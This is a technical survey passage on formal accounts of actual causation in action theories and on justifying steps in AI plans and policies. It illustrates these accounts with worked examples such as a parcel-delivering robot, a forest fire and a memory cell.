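Regression also handles effects that depend on circumstances. *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?* (Liu and Belle, 2025) describes a robot that handles blocks, where dropping a block breaks it only if it is fragile. Regressing "block C is broken" through dropping C gives "C is fragile, or C is already broken". Regression therefore recovers the conditions an action needed to have its effect, while the precondition axiom supplies those it needed to happen.

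### The procedure

Batusov and Soutchanski start from an observation that they take to be self-evident. If an action turned the outcome from false to true, and no later action turned it back, then that action is a cause of the outcome. They then apply the same idea to whatever the action needed. As a procedure, the definition runs as follows:

1. Find the action that turned the outcome from false to true for good. The outcome was false just before it and true from then until the end of the history.
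2. Regress the outcome through that action and add the action's precondition.
3. Cut the history off just before that action, treat the new condition as the outcome, and return to step 1.
4. Stop when no remaining action achieved the condition.

Let σ be the history and φ the outcome. An action α performed in situation σ′ is the primary cause if φ is false in σ′ and true in do(α, σ′) and every later situation up to σ. The next problem is ⟨σ′, ρ[φ, α] ∧ Π⟩, where ρ[φ, α] is the result of regressing φ through α and Π is α's precondition. The actions found across the rounds are the achievement causes, and together they form the causal chain. At most one action can qualify in each round, so a history has only one chain for a given outcome.

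For the parcel robot, the procedure takes three rounds.

| Round | History considered | Condition to explain | Action that achieved it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take, wave, unlock, signal, deliver | The parcel is delivered | Deliver |
| 2 | Take, wave, unlock, signal | The door is unlocked | Unlock |
| 3 | Take, wave | The robot has the key | Take |

In round 1, regressing "delivered" through the delivery gives "true", because delivering always works when it is possible. Only the precondition that the door be unlocked remains, so round 2 traces that. The door was locked after the wave and stayed unlocked once the robot unlocked it. The signal is not counted as a cause because the door was already unlocked when it arrived. Unlocking the door required the key, which the robot took at step 1, and the wave changed nothing. Taking the key had no preconditions, so the procedure stops.

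The chain is therefore take, unlock, deliver, which are presumably the three events most people would name. The Halpern–Pearl test could find them only in a model with variables that record which unlocking released the lock. Here, the order of actions in the history provides that information.

The backward procedure is also less sensitive to the choice of fluents than the NESS definition of Sarmiento and colleagues. With separate fluents for "released by key" and "released by signal", the NESS definition counts both unlockings as causes. The backward procedure treats "released by key or released by signal" as one condition, which became true when the robot turned its key, so it still excludes the signal. For the same reason, closing a second switch in parallel with one that is already closed is not an achievement cause of the shock.

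The procedure finds no cause in three cases. If the outcome is false at the end of the history, there is nothing to explain. If it is a logical truth, it needs no cause. If it is not a logical truth but held from the start, Batusov and Soutchanski attribute it to an unknowable cause in the initial situation. If the door had been unlocked from the start, the causal chain would contain only the delivery.

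In the parcel history, the search finds every cause after the first through preconditions alone, but in some histories it must also consider the conditions under which an action has its effect. Suppose that Liu and Belle's robot picks up a sturdy block D, quenches it (cools it so fast that it becomes fragile) and drops it, and it breaks. The drop is the primary cause. It was possible because the robot was holding D, and it broke D because D was fragile. The condition for the next round is therefore "the robot is holding D, and D is fragile or already broken". Quenching made that true, and picking up D made the quenching possible, so all three actions are causes. The robot could have dropped D without quenching it, so a search that followed only preconditions would have missed the quenching.

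*Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (2019) uses this definition, and Khan and colleagues still used a version of it in 2026.

### The forest fire in both orders

Batusov and Soutchanski test their definition on two versions of Halpern's forest fire example. The fire is a separate event whose precondition is "match and lightning" in one version and "match or lightning" in the other. In each version, the match may be dropped before or after the lightning strikes, so there are four cases.

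| History | Causes if both are needed | Causes if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Match, lightning, fire | Match, lightning, fire | Match, fire |
| Lightning, match, fire | Lightning, match, fire | Lightning, fire |

If the fire requires both a match and lightning, the later event completes the condition. Regressing through that event leaves the earlier one to be explained, so both are part of the causal chain, whichever came first. If either is enough, the first event makes the condition true and the second is not part of the chain.

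Batusov and Soutchanski admit that leaving out the lightning may look like a limitation. They reply that if the story doesn't specify the order, one should consider every history that fits it, and together these histories identify both the match and the lightning as causes. If the story puts the match first, the match preempted the lightning and it is right to leave the lightning out. Their example has a small inconsistency, because they treat the fire as a natural event, which has to occur as soon as it can. When a match is enough, the fire should therefore start before the lightning strikes, though correcting this would not change the causes.

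The order of actions in the history has to match the order of the physical events that determine the outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2020) uses separate actions for throwing and hitting to model Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. If Billy throws first but Suzy's rock hits first, the causes are Suzy's throw and her rock's hit. If the action theory had a throw break the bottle immediately, the cause would be Billy's throw instead.

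Considering every order helps when nobody knows which event came first, but it does not describe simultaneous events. Batusov and Soutchanski acknowledge that a broader definition needs explicit time and concurrent actions. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2025) provide part of this in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, where all agents move at once and each combined move counts as a single action. The original procedure still works on these combined actions, but it returns moves that did nothing alongside moves that mattered. Karimian et al. therefore replace as many moves as possible with waiting, provided the remaining moves still suffice for the effect.

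In Karimian and colleagues' version of the bottle story, Suzy has small stones and needs two throws, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one. Suzy's second throw and Billy's only throw land at the same time. The refined definition returns two causal chains. One contains Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and the other contains Billy picking up his stone and throwing it. Neither chain contains both final throws, because either throw would have been enough. Karimian and colleagues compare this to an election in which a candidate needs six votes and gets seven. Calling all seven votes the cause would be excessive, but any six of them can count as the cause.

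If the robot's key and the remote signal released the lock at the same instant, this approach would presumably give one chain through the key and another through the signal.

### How achievement causes relate to Halpern–Pearl causes

Achievement causes and Halpern–Pearl causes are defined very differently, but Batusov and Soutchanski prove that they match closely when causal models are translated into the situation calculus. The translation has a single fluent, which records the value of each variable, and two kinds of action. The action get(X, x) computes the value of X from its equation. It becomes possible as soon as the values so far determine the result, even if some variables in the equation have no value yet. The action set(X, x) ignores the equation and forces a value on X, which represents an intervention. At the start, only the exogenous variables have values. Both actions are possible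 only if X has no value yet, so a variable keeps the first value it receives.

A history is complete when every variable has a value. The equations usually leave the order of computation partly open, so one causal model has many complete histories. For finite models without loops, and for histories without interventions, the theorem has two parts:

- X = x is a cause by itself under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition if and only if get(X, x) is in the outcome's causal chain in every complete history.
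- X = x is part of a cause if and only if get(X, x) is in the outcome's causal chain in at least one complete history.

Batusov and Soutchanski sketch the proof of the first part and describe the second as similar but more involved.

When either the match or the lightning is enough to start the forest fire, there are four complete histories, because the fire's value can be computed as soon as one of them has a value, and the other's value can be computed before or after the fire's. The match is in the causal chain in the two histories where it is computed first, and the lightning is in the chain in the other two. Neither is in the chain in all four, so neither is a cause by itself, but each is part of a cause. Halpern's definition gives the same answer.

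The theorem also reproduces the previous section's results for the parcel robot in both causal models. In the key-or-remote model, either the robot's unlocking or the signal can make "the door is unlocked" true, so some causal chains go through the unlocking and others through the signal, and each is part of a cause. In the model that records which unlocking worked, the fact that the signal was sent never determines whether it released the lock, because that also depends on whether the key had already done so. Every causal chain therefore includes the key and the robot's unlocking, and none includes the signal.

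However, the theorem concerns translated models, not action theories written directly for a domain. A translated history follows the order in which one computes the variables. One can compute the signal's variable before the key's, even though the signal arrived later. The signal is therefore part of a cause in the translated key-or-remote model but not an achievement cause in the actual history. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different descriptions of the same events.

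The translated histories also cannot represent relocking a door, dropping a key or repairing a fault, because a variable never changes once it has a value. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the two definitions agree about histories in which one action undoes another. It also does not guarantee that a natural causal model and a natural action theory of the same story will agree. For example, flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival in Batusov and Soutchanski's action theory of the train story, but it is a cause under Halpern's definition in a model with a variable for each track.

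### Contribution, preemption and endurance

The backward procedure gives sensible answers in these examples, but it would be good to have a reason to expect that elsewhere. Khan and Soutchanski look for one by asking what an achievement cause must be like. They propose three necessary properties:

- **Contribution.** Each part of the cause must help to achieve the effect.
- **No preemption.** Nothing else may have achieved the effect first.
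- **Endurance.** No later action in the history may make the effect false.

The main example is a car that can download security patches but is still open to attack. Hacker H1 waits at intersection I2 and can take over any car there by intercepting the signal from its key fob. Hacker H2 can attack from anywhere, but only if the car's software is out of date. The car starts at I1, unpatched and not yet hacked. The effect to explain is that some car is hacked at the end of the action history.

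| Step | Event | Is the car hacked afterwards? | Cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H2 hacks the car remotely | Yes | No, because step 2 undoes it |
| 2 | The owner recovers the car | No | No |
| 3 | The car installs the patches | No | No |
| 4 | The driver goes from I1 to I2 | No | Yes |
| 5 | H1 hacks the car through its key fob | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | A hacker erases the patches | Yes | No |
| 7 | H2 hacks the car remotely again | Yes | No, because step 5 preempts it |

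Neither of H2's two attacks is a cause. The attack at step 1 worked but its effect did not last, and the car was already hacked by the time of the attack at step 7. To distinguish repeated actions like these, Khan and Soutchanski define a cause as a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and the situation in which it occurred. The drive at step 4 is a cause because H1 could attack only a car at the same intersection.

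The effect here, "some car is hacked", does not name a particular car. The situation calculus can express it as an ordinary formula, but a causal model could not if the number of cars were unknown.

The formal definition builds up the three properties in stages. An action contributes directly to an effect if it turns the effect from false to true, which already excludes step 7. It contributes indirectly if it does the same for the precondition and regressed effect of a later contributor, and that condition stays true until the later action occurs. A chain of contributors that cannot be extended further into the past is an actual contributing cause. The chain is also an enduring producer if the final effect lasts until the end of the history. Khan and Soutchanski define an actual achievement cause as an enduring producer, and prove that an enduring producer is the same as a causal chain in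 Batusov and Soutchanski's sense.

This proof is a useful check because it shows that the backward procedure satisfies all three properties. It is weaker as independent support because the definition of an enduring producer already contains regression and preconditions, the main parts of the earlier definition, so the two were likely to agree.

Khan and Soutchanski also want to connect achievement causes with counterfactuals. They first try a version of the but-for test that removes an action together with any later actions that its removal makes impossible. This works in the car history, because without the key-fob attack nobody can erase the patches, so H2's second attack is impossible and the car stays safe. But if the car never installed the patches, H2's second attack would succeed without H1, and the test would no longer identify H1's attack as a cause.

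They check the effect just before the last action in the chain instead of at the end of the history. The car was not hacked just before H1's attack, so the attack passes the test, and whatever H2 did later does not affect the result. This avoids preemption but provides only a very weak counterfactual. It compares the moments before and after the attack and does not cover what would have happened if H1 had stayed at home.

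They also draw a connection with J. L. Mackie's account of causes, a forerunner of the NESS test. Mackie called a cause an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. H1's attack is insufficient alone because it needs the car to be at I2. The attack and the drive together are sufficient, but they are unnecessary in the history without patches, where H2 would have hacked the car anyway. Mackie's account has trouble with preemption. Khan and Soutchanski avoid this trouble by using the order of the actions to select the right sufficient condition.

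One of their propositions gives a practical way to check a causal chain. Performing only the actions in the chain, in order from the start, produces the effect, and no smaller selection of them does. For the parcel robot, take, unlock and deliver are enough, and leaving out any of them keeps the parcel outside. The but-for test therefore gives the right answer once the preempted signal is removed. But the proposition needs an exception for histories where one action undoes something and another restores it. If a door starts open, someone closes it, and the robot opens it and walks in, the opening is in the chain even though walking in would have been enough on its own.

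### What kept the outcome true

A causal chain stops at the action that achieved the outcome for good, so it leaves out all later events, some of which may explain why the outcome lasted. Batusov and Soutchanski illustrate this with a memory cell in a digital circuit. Each time the clock ticks, the cell copies its data line to its output, but only if at least one of two enable lines is high. All the lines start low and the output starts off.

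| Step | Event | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clock comes on | Off |
| 2 | The data line goes high | Off |
| 3 | The clock ticks | Off |
| 4 | Enable line 1 goes high | Off |
| 5 | Enable line 2 goes high | Off |
| 6 | The clock ticks | On |
| 7 | Enable line 1 goes low | On |
| 8 | Enable line 2 goes low | On |
| 9 | The clock ticks | On |
| 10 | The data line goes low | On |
| 11 | The clock ticks | On |

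The causal chain for the output being on at the end consists of steps 1, 2, 4 and 6. The tick at step 3 did nothing because the cell was not yet enabled, and step 5 did nothing because the cell was already enabled. The chain explains well how the output came on, but it omits the events that kept it on, which were both enable lines going low. The data line was low at the last tick, so the output would have gone off if the cell had still been enabled.

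Batusov and Soutchanski call an action a threat if it could make the outcome false in some possible situation but did not do so in this history. To find what protected the outcome, they regress the outcome through the threat and look for the achievement cause of the resulting condition. They call that action a maintenance cause.

Tracing the causes in the memory cell takes more than one stage. The last tick was harmless as long as the cell was disabled or the data line was high. Lowering the data line at step 10 threatened that condition, but it was harmless because step 8 had already disabled the cell. They therefore propose a broader definition of an actual cause, which covers all the achievement and maintenance causes found by repeating the search until there are no more. Step 8 is an actual cause under this definition.

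The memory cell also shows that one of Khan and Soutchanski's theorems is too strong. Under that theorem, an action is an achievement cause if the effect would not have held without it. Without step 8, the last tick would have switched the output off, yet step 8 is not an achievement cause. Their proof covers how an effect comes about but not what keeps it true. The proof that the two definitions coincide does not rely on this theorem.

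The achievement causes are probably enough to explain how a parcel got inside. Explaining why it is still there that evening, after somebody has tried to steal it, may also require mentioning whoever locked the door behind the robot.

### The shortest opening stretch

Liu and Belle object that the recursive definitions make it hard to see what the cause will be in a given case, because they try to handle counterfactuals, preemption and indirect causes all at once. They offer a simpler test, built on the replay rule that the but-for test used earlier. Instead of single actions, it considers opening stretches of the history. The cause is the shortest opening stretch that meets two conditions:

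- The outcome holds at the end of the stretch and at every later point in the history.
- If one removes the stretch and replays the remaining actions from the start, skipping any that have become impossible, the outcome is false at the end.

Suppose a robot picks up the fragile block C, drops it, and then picks up D. The outcome is that C is broken. The first two actions meet both conditions, since picking up D does not break C. The test therefore excludes the last action.

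However, the test cannot drop a useless action from the middle. In the parcel history, the outcome holds only after step 5, so the shortest opening stretch that meets the first condition is the whole history. Without those events, nothing delivers the parcel, so the second condition holds too. The test therefore returns all five events, including the wave and the remote signal. If the robot had waved again on its way out, the test would have dropped that second wave but kept the one at step 2.

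The test can also keep an unnecessary action at the end. Suppose we ask only why the door was unlocked after step 4. It was unlocked from step 3 onwards, but if we remove the first three steps and replay the signal, the signal unlocks it. The second condition therefore fails, and the stretch has to grow until it includes the signal. Liu and Belle recognise that this may seem counterintuitive. They get the same result for a robot that picks up C and then D, where the outcome is that it is holding C or D. They point out that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition also makes the two actions a joint cause if the model leaves out their order. But an action history records the order, and the test does not use it in such cases.

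Their clearest example of the test's limits involves competing sequences of actions. The robot picks up C and drops it, then picks up D, quenches it and drops it. The outcome is that C or D is broken. The causal chain is the first two actions, which broke C. But the shortest stretch that passes the test also includes picking up D, because the robot can still break D if only the first two actions are removed. If the first three are removed, the robot isn't holding D, so it can neither quench nor drop it, and nothing breaks.

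Liu and Belle defend including the third action on counterfactual grounds, because removing it blocks the other route to the outcome. They also concede that the test handles such cases badly. When several sequences of actions compete to produce an outcome, the test generally returns every sequence except the last, plus part of the last. It has particular trouble when the actions of different sequences are mixed together in the history. They do not conclude from the comparison that one formalism is better than another.

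Liu and Belle prove that the shortest qualifying stretch always contains the whole causal chain, so the test never misses an achievement cause. But the complete history also always contains the whole chain, and the test returns the complete history for the parcel robot.

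## Explaining why a step is in the plan

A causal chain explains how an outcome came about, but people can also ask what a step is for before the robot has moved, when there is no history to test. Planning researchers usually answer from the plan itself, by pointing to what the step supplies to later steps or by checking whether the plan would still work without it.

### Causal links

Lindner and Olz write a causal link as (A, e, B), meaning that step A makes the fact e true, a later step B has e as a precondition, and no step between them makes e false. The link is (Init, e, B) if e was true from the start, and (A, e, Goal) if e is part of the goal and stays true to the end of the plan.

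Some planners build their plans out of these links. For a plan from any other planner, a program can read the links off afterwards. It takes each precondition of each step, and each fact in the goal, goes back through the plan from that point, and stops at the nearest step that makes the fact true. If the parcel robot plans to take the key, unlock the door and deliver the parcel, there are three links between its steps and the goal:

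- (take, the robot has the key, unlock)
- (unlock, the door is unlocked, deliver)
- (deliver, the parcel is delivered, Goal)

The usual explanation turns each link into a sentence of the form "the robot did A to achieve e, which enables B". For example, the robot unlocks the door to have it unlocked, which enables the delivery. Programs can compute the links quickly, and Lindner and Olz accept that these explanations work well in many domains. They object that in some cases the links give a strange answer or none.

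Suppose a robot has to serve a coke and leave one in the fridge at the end. The fridge holds only one, so the robot serves it and then puts in another. Refilling requires an empty fridge, and serving the coke emptied it, so a causal link runs from serving to refilling. The usual explanation is therefore that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge. This treats emptying the fridge as the purpose of serving, when it was a side effect that the robot had to fix.

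A rule that prefers links leading straight to the goal can avoid this when "the coke is served" is itself a goal. The rule doesn't help if the goal is to get paid and payment requires that the coke has been served, because serving then has no direct link to the goal.

The coke example also shows that links are not transitive. Serving enables refilling, and refilling puts coke in the fridge, so chaining the two links could lead one to conclude wrongly that serving the coke achieves there being coke in the fridge. Chaining is harmless in the example with the key, the unlocking and the delivery, and without it an explanation of a long plan has to list every step. The backward search for achievement causes has a similar problem in the coke example, because it also counts serving as a cause of there being coke in the fridge.

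In another example, a person orders coffee with water, and the robot's goal is to have served coffee, served water and served a drink. Serving either one achieves the third part. Nothing in the links justifies saying that the robot served the coffee, rather than the water, to provide a drink. Picking whichever came first doesn't help, because the robot could have served them in either order. The program would need information that coffee is the main drink and that the water merely comes with it.

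In a final example, a robot passes too close to someone and then says sorry. It obviously said sorry because it passed too close, but no link connects the two steps, since breaking a social norm is not a precondition of apologising.

### What makes a step necessary

Lindner and Olz fix this by separating facts that make a step possible from facts that make it necessary, which they call demanders. Let the plan be A₀, …, Aₙ₋₁, and let e be a fact that holds just before step Aₜ. Suppose e had been false at that moment and everything else had been the same. If the robot could then have skipped Aₜ and still reached the goal with some selection of the later steps Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₙ₋₁, in their original order, then e is a demander of Aₜ. A precondition that is not a demander is a proper enabler.

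If there had still been coke in the fridge after the serving, the robot could have stopped there. The empty fridge is therefore a demander of the refilling, and the explanation is that serving the coke left the fridge empty, so it had to be refilled. Likewise, if passing close had not broken a norm, the robot would not have needed to apologise. The test finds this connection even though the apology has no preconditions. In the parcel plan, the key makes it possible to unlock the door, but the step is needed because the door is locked. The causal links leave out the locked door because having the key is the only precondition of unlocking.

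The result depends on the goal, as it should. Suppose a robot carries a chair from an office to a hallway. The chair's starting location merely enables the move if the goal is to have the chair in the hallway, but makes the move necessary if the goal is to get it out of the office.

The test for a demander changes a fact and checks whether the robot would still have had to act, whereas the but-for test removes an event.

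Lindner and Olz tried the method on a robot that asked someone to open a laboratory door, went in, and asked someone to close the door again so that the noise would not disturb the office. Computing all the links and their wording took 120 milliseconds. But deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Lindner and Olz assume that the plan contains no unnecessary steps, and they leave open when links can safely be chained and how to choose between the coffee and the water.

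### Steps that a plan could do without

Real plans often contain superfluous steps. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025), Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp study planners that look for a workable plan rather than the best one. In the most extreme cases they highlight, they could delete 50% of the steps in one planner's plans for a data network and 55% of those in another's plans for hiking trips. By contrast, every step of an optimal plan is needed, as noted in *ACPBench* (2024), a set of questions that tests language models on planning. In one type of question, the model must decide whether a step, or two neighbouring steps, can be deleted.

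Planning researchers call a step justified if the plan needs it. *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications* (Fink and Yang, 1993), which extends their 1992 paper, distinguishes several grades of justification.

The weakest is backward justification, which requires a chain of causal links from the step to the goal. Suppose the goal is a cup of hot water, and the plan is to pour hot water from a kettle into the cup and then microwave the cup. The microwave step is backward-justified because it is the last step that makes the water hot, even though the water was already hot. Fink and Yang compare this to two researchers who independently make the same discovery, where the second usually gets no credit.

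A step is well-justified if deleting it alone makes the plan fail. This test rules out steps that are useless on their own, but it can miss groups of useless steps. Suppose the goal is to have a full cup of water in a microwave, and the plan is to fill the cup, empty it, fill it again and put it in the microwave. Without the emptying, the second filling is impossible because the cup is already full. Without the second filling, the cup is empty when it goes into the microwave. Both steps are therefore well-justified, even though the plan would still work if they were deleted together.

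A plan is perfectly justified if deleting any group of its steps would stop it from reaching the goal. This is hard to check because a plan with n steps has 2ⁿ subsequences, and the steps of a useless group may be scattered among useful ones. Fink and Yang report that finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard.

They therefore offer a greedy check as a compromise. It deletes a step, then keeps deleting any steps that have become impossible until all the remaining steps are possible. If those steps still reach the goal, the original step was not needed. In the cup plan, deleting the emptying step makes the second filling impossible, so the check deletes that too. For a plan in a fixed order, the whole procedure takes O((P + E)n²) time, where P and E are the total numbers of preconditions and effects. The check is nearly the same as the replay rule that Liu and Belle applied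 to action histories three decades later.

A plan can also have more than one perfectly justified version. Salerno and colleagues give an abstract example that one can picture with three lamps, all of which have to be on. The first step lights lamps 1 and 2 together, the second puts both out, and the remaining steps light lamps 1, 3 and 2 separately. Since the second step undoes the first, one could delete both, which leaves three steps that are all needed. One could also keep only the first step and the step that lights lamp 3. Whether the plan needs the first step therefore depends on which version one has in mind.

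Salerno and colleagues also look for steps that belong to every working version of a plan. Some are easy to find, such as the only step that achieves part of the goal, but finding them all is again computationally hard. The problem is even harder if a plan leaves the order of some steps open. *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans* (Olz and Bercher, 2019) shows that, for such plans, deciding whether even a single step can be removed is NP-complete when ordering constraints may be added afterwards to repair the plan.

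Useless groups of actions also matter when a user asks why the planner didn't use a particular action. A program can answer by forcing that action into a new plan and comparing it with the original. The method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* ensures that a chain of facts leads from the forced action to a goal, but the action may still belong to a useless group that could be deleted. The comparison could then make the user's suggestion look worse than it is.

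Deletion also relies on hindsight. If an agent searches two cupboards for a cup and finds it in the second, opening the first was unnecessary, but the agent could not have known that. *LAMB* (2026), which concerns agents built on large language models, therefore judges redundancy using only the information available before the action. An action is redundant if it reveals nothing new, changes nothing relevant to the task and satisfies no precondition of a later step. Opening the first cupboard is not redundant by this definition, but opening it again normally would be.

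### Justification compared with actual causation

These tests were designed for plans, but we can also apply them to the parcel history, including the wave and the remote signal. The results differ sharply from the achievement causes.

| Event | Backward-justified | Well-justified | Passes the greedy check | Achievement cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Waving at the camera | No | No | No | No |
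| The robot's unlocking | No | No | No | Yes |
| The remote signal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Delivering the parcel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Backward justification selects the wrong unlocking because it picks the last event that could have supplied the fact rather than the one that changed it. Well-justification keeps the key but not the unlocking, and the but-for test would do the same without the replay rule. The greedy check avoids this problem, but it keeps only the delivery, as the but-for test does.

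Perfect justification can also give the wrong explanation. The history has two perfectly justified versions: take the key, unlock and deliver, or send the signal and deliver. If every step has the same cost, the version with the signal has the lower total cost and would be a sensible plan for the next delivery, but it does not correctly explain this one.

Justification concerns what would be enough to reach the goal, and an unused backup may be enough. Preemption is therefore no problem for someone who only wants a shorter plan. In another of Fink and Yang's examples, the robot heats cold water on a stove, pours it into a cup and then microwaves it. Someone shortening the plan can drop either the stove or the microwave. But an explanation of why the water in the cup became hot has to cite the stove, because it had heated the water before the microwave came on. Justification can still help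 with causal explanation by filtering the causes that a test has already found.

### Policies

A fixed sequence of steps works if each action has only one possible result. If actions can turn out in several ways, a planner may produce a policy, which assigns an action to each state that the agent might reach. It is then unclear what deleting a step means. If the agent does nothing in a state, it stays there and never uses the rest of the policy.

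Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (2023), solve this by taking every run of the policy that leads from the state in question to the goal and deleting the action wherever the policy chose it in that state. The action is required if none of the shortened sequences could reach the goal, however the remaining actions turned out. For a policy with only one possible run, this condition is the same as well-justification.

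A modified planning problem with two copies of every fact removes the need to list all the runs. One copy tracks the state that the policy responds to, so the run continues as usual. The other tracks the facts that satisfy preconditions and goals. The action under test changes only the first copy, so it keeps the run going without helping to satisfy any later precondition or goal. If a planner cannot solve the modified problem, the action is required.

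Their example is a policy for getting to the office that begins with ordering donuts. The bakery may send maple-glazed donuts or strawberry ones with a milkshake coupon. Many different runs can follow, but every successful one involves bribing a security guard. One guard accepts only maple donuts, and the other accepts a strawberry donut with a cup of coffee. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore link the donut order to facts that must become true in every successful run. The donuts are needed to bribe the guard, the bribe to get the executive parking spot, the spot to use the executive lift, and the lift to reach the office.

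In tests of the method on five standard sets of planning problems, the average share of required steps ranged from 75% to 100%. Checking a step took under three seconds on average in four of the sets, but 81 seconds in the fifth, where the largest problem had almost 400,000 facts. The definition is also very demanding. A step that is vital in nearly every run does not count as required if one run could succeed without it, and a policy may reach its goal without having any required steps.

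### Steps that are always necessary

Zhang and Darwiche (2024), in *Which Actions Are Always Necessary in Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning?*, start from a single run, without needing the policy behind it. In their example, a car has to get from A to E, and any move may cause a flat tyre. The car drives from A to B and gets a flat tyre, picks up a spare, changes the tyre, and drives on to C and then E. All five actions were necessary in this run. But if the tyre had not gone flat on the first move, the car could have reached E without the spare or the tyre change, so only the three moves are always necessary.

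To find such actions, Zhang and Darwiche draw a graph with an arrow from one action to a later one if the earlier action could supply part of what the later one needs. They then look for cuts, which are sets of arrows whose removal separates the start from the goal. At least one of the actions behind each cut has to stay in the sequence. If only one action is behind a cut, that action is necessary.

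Sometimes a group of steps is necessary even though no single step in it is. In one published example, an agent holds a hot block that may explode when put down, destroying whatever is underneath. The block is safe once it has exploded, and the agent has to get it onto a table without destroying the table. The agent puts the block on a second block, where nothing happens, then on a third, where it explodes, and finally on the table. At least one of the two trial placements is necessary, but neither is necessary by itself.

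If the block explodes at the first placement instead, the method counts that placement as always necessary, even though the list of actions is the same. This is because Zhang and Darwiche consider only actions that were necessary in the actual run, which now excludes the second placement. "Always" therefore covers other possible outcomes of the necessary actions, but not every way of using the original list.

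An actual cause need not be always necessary. The tyre change helped the car to reach E on this occasion, so an explanation of the arrival should include it. An action can also be necessary in Zhang and Darwiche's sense without having caused anything. If the driver's first attempt to change the tyre fails and the second succeeds, their definition counts the failed attempt as necessary in that run because it could have worked. That chance of success may justify the attempt, but the attempt did not help to bring about the arrival.

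### Counterfactual plans

Another approach is to look for a different plan with a different result, rather than deleting steps. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) defines a counterfactual explanation of an outcome as the closest sequence of possible actions that would have reversed it. If a robot picks up a sturdy block and drops it without breaking it, the closest sequence that breaks it might be to pick it up, quench it and drop it. The explanation is then that the block didn't break because nobody had made it fragile.

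The explanation depends on what "closest" means. Belle first compares the lengths of the two sequences, then the number of fluents they involve, and finally both together. Counting fluents alone would allow pointless extra actions, such as picking up and dropping another block first. Length alone can also select the wrong sequence. Suppose the robot picks up a fragile block, drops it and repairs it. Belle explains why the block is intact by giving the same sequence without the repair, which leaves it broken. But picking up the block, quenching it and dropping it would also leave it broken, and that sequence is closer in length because it has as many actions as the original.

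Belle extends the definition to what the agent knows. Suppose a robot drops a block without knowing that it is glass, and so does not know that the block has broken. The explanation can add an action, such as checking the material before the drop, or the missing fact that the block is glass. It can also replace a false belief held by the robot.

A counterfactual plan shows how to get a different result, but not necessarily what caused the actual one. For example, the parcel would stay outside if the robot skipped the delivery, or if somebody relocked the door just before it. The relocking never happened, so it cannot be an actual cause, and the key appears in neither alternative.

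A counterfactual can also change the planning problem instead of the plan. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods that alter the facts, the available actions, the initial state or the goal, and finds no framework that unifies them. In an example from *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025), a driver has to deliver meat and coffee, but the truck is at the depot and the driver is at the coffee shop with no way to walk back. No plan exists, so Belle's method has no action sequence to start from, and there is no history to test for actual causes. Gigante and colleagues look for the smallest change to the problem that would allow a suitable plan, here starting the driver at the depot.

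## Achievement causes that are true but irrelevant

The backward procedure for finding achievement causes correctly excludes the wave and the remote signal from the causes in the parcel history. In other histories, it returns actions that hardly anyone would mention. An achievement cause is irrelevant if it passes the formal test but does not help explain the outcome.

### A light switched on, off and on again

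Suppose a light has an "on" button that works only while the light is off, and an "off" button that works only while it is on. The action theory is short:

- Poss(on, s) ↔ ¬Lit(s)
- Poss(off, s) ↔ Lit(s)
- Lit(do(a, s)) ↔ a = on ∨ (Lit(s) ∧ a ≠ off)

The light starts off. Somebody switches it on, then off, then on again. The backward procedure explains why it is now on as follows.

| Round | History considered | Condition to explain | Action that achieved it for good |
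|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On, off, on | The light is on | The second "on" |
| 2 | On, off | The light is off | "Off" |
| 3 | On | The light is on | The first "on" |

In round 1, regressing "the light is on" through the second "on" gives "true", so only the precondition that the light was off remains. Switching the light off achieved this precondition, and was possible only because the light was on. The procedure therefore counts switching the light off as a cause of its being on. If people had used the light all week, the chain would contain every press since Monday. Liu and Belle's shortest opening stretch is also the whole history.

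The but-for test does better here, as long as the replay skips impossible actions. Without "off", the second "on" is impossible, but the light is still on from the first. Without the first "on", "off" is impossible and the second "on" works as before. Only removing the second "on" leaves the light off.

Khan and colleagues give an example with the same structure. The cooling system of a nuclear power plant fails, somebody repairs it, and it fails again, with radiation measurements before, between and after these events. The outcome is that the cooling system has failed. Under their definition, both failures and the repair are causes, but the measurements are not. They explain that the first failure made the repair possible, and that the second failure would not have been possible without the repair. This is true, but without the repair the system would still be out of order, so the repair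 is an odd thing to cite when explaining why it is out of order now.

Their explanation shows that the irrelevant causes come from a shift from explaining a state to explaining an event. The question was why the system was broken, but after the first round the procedure looks for what made the second failure possible. The second failure depended on the repair, while the system's being broken did not.

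Irrelevant causes can also arise without preconditions. Suppose the light has a single push-button that reverses its state and always works. Regressing "the light is on" through a press gives "the light was off", so three presses again produce a chain of three causes. This time each press also passes the but-for test, because with one press fewer the light would end up off. But that assumes the other presses would still have happened, and someone who wants light has no reason to press the button when the light is already on.

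A similar pattern appears in philosophical arguments about whether causation is transitive, that is, whether a cause of a cause is always a cause. In an example by Christopher Hitchcock, which *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) analyses, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, dodges and survives. The boulder caused the dodge and the dodge caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival. In a medical example from *Causes and Explanations*, which sets out Halpern and Pearl's definition, Monday's treatment causes a patient to go untreated on Tuesday, and this keeps the patient alive because a second dose would be fatal. Yet Monday's treatment is not a cause of the patient's being alive. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows such breaks in a chain, whereas the backward procedure automatically counts whatever achieved the conditions for one cause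 as another cause.

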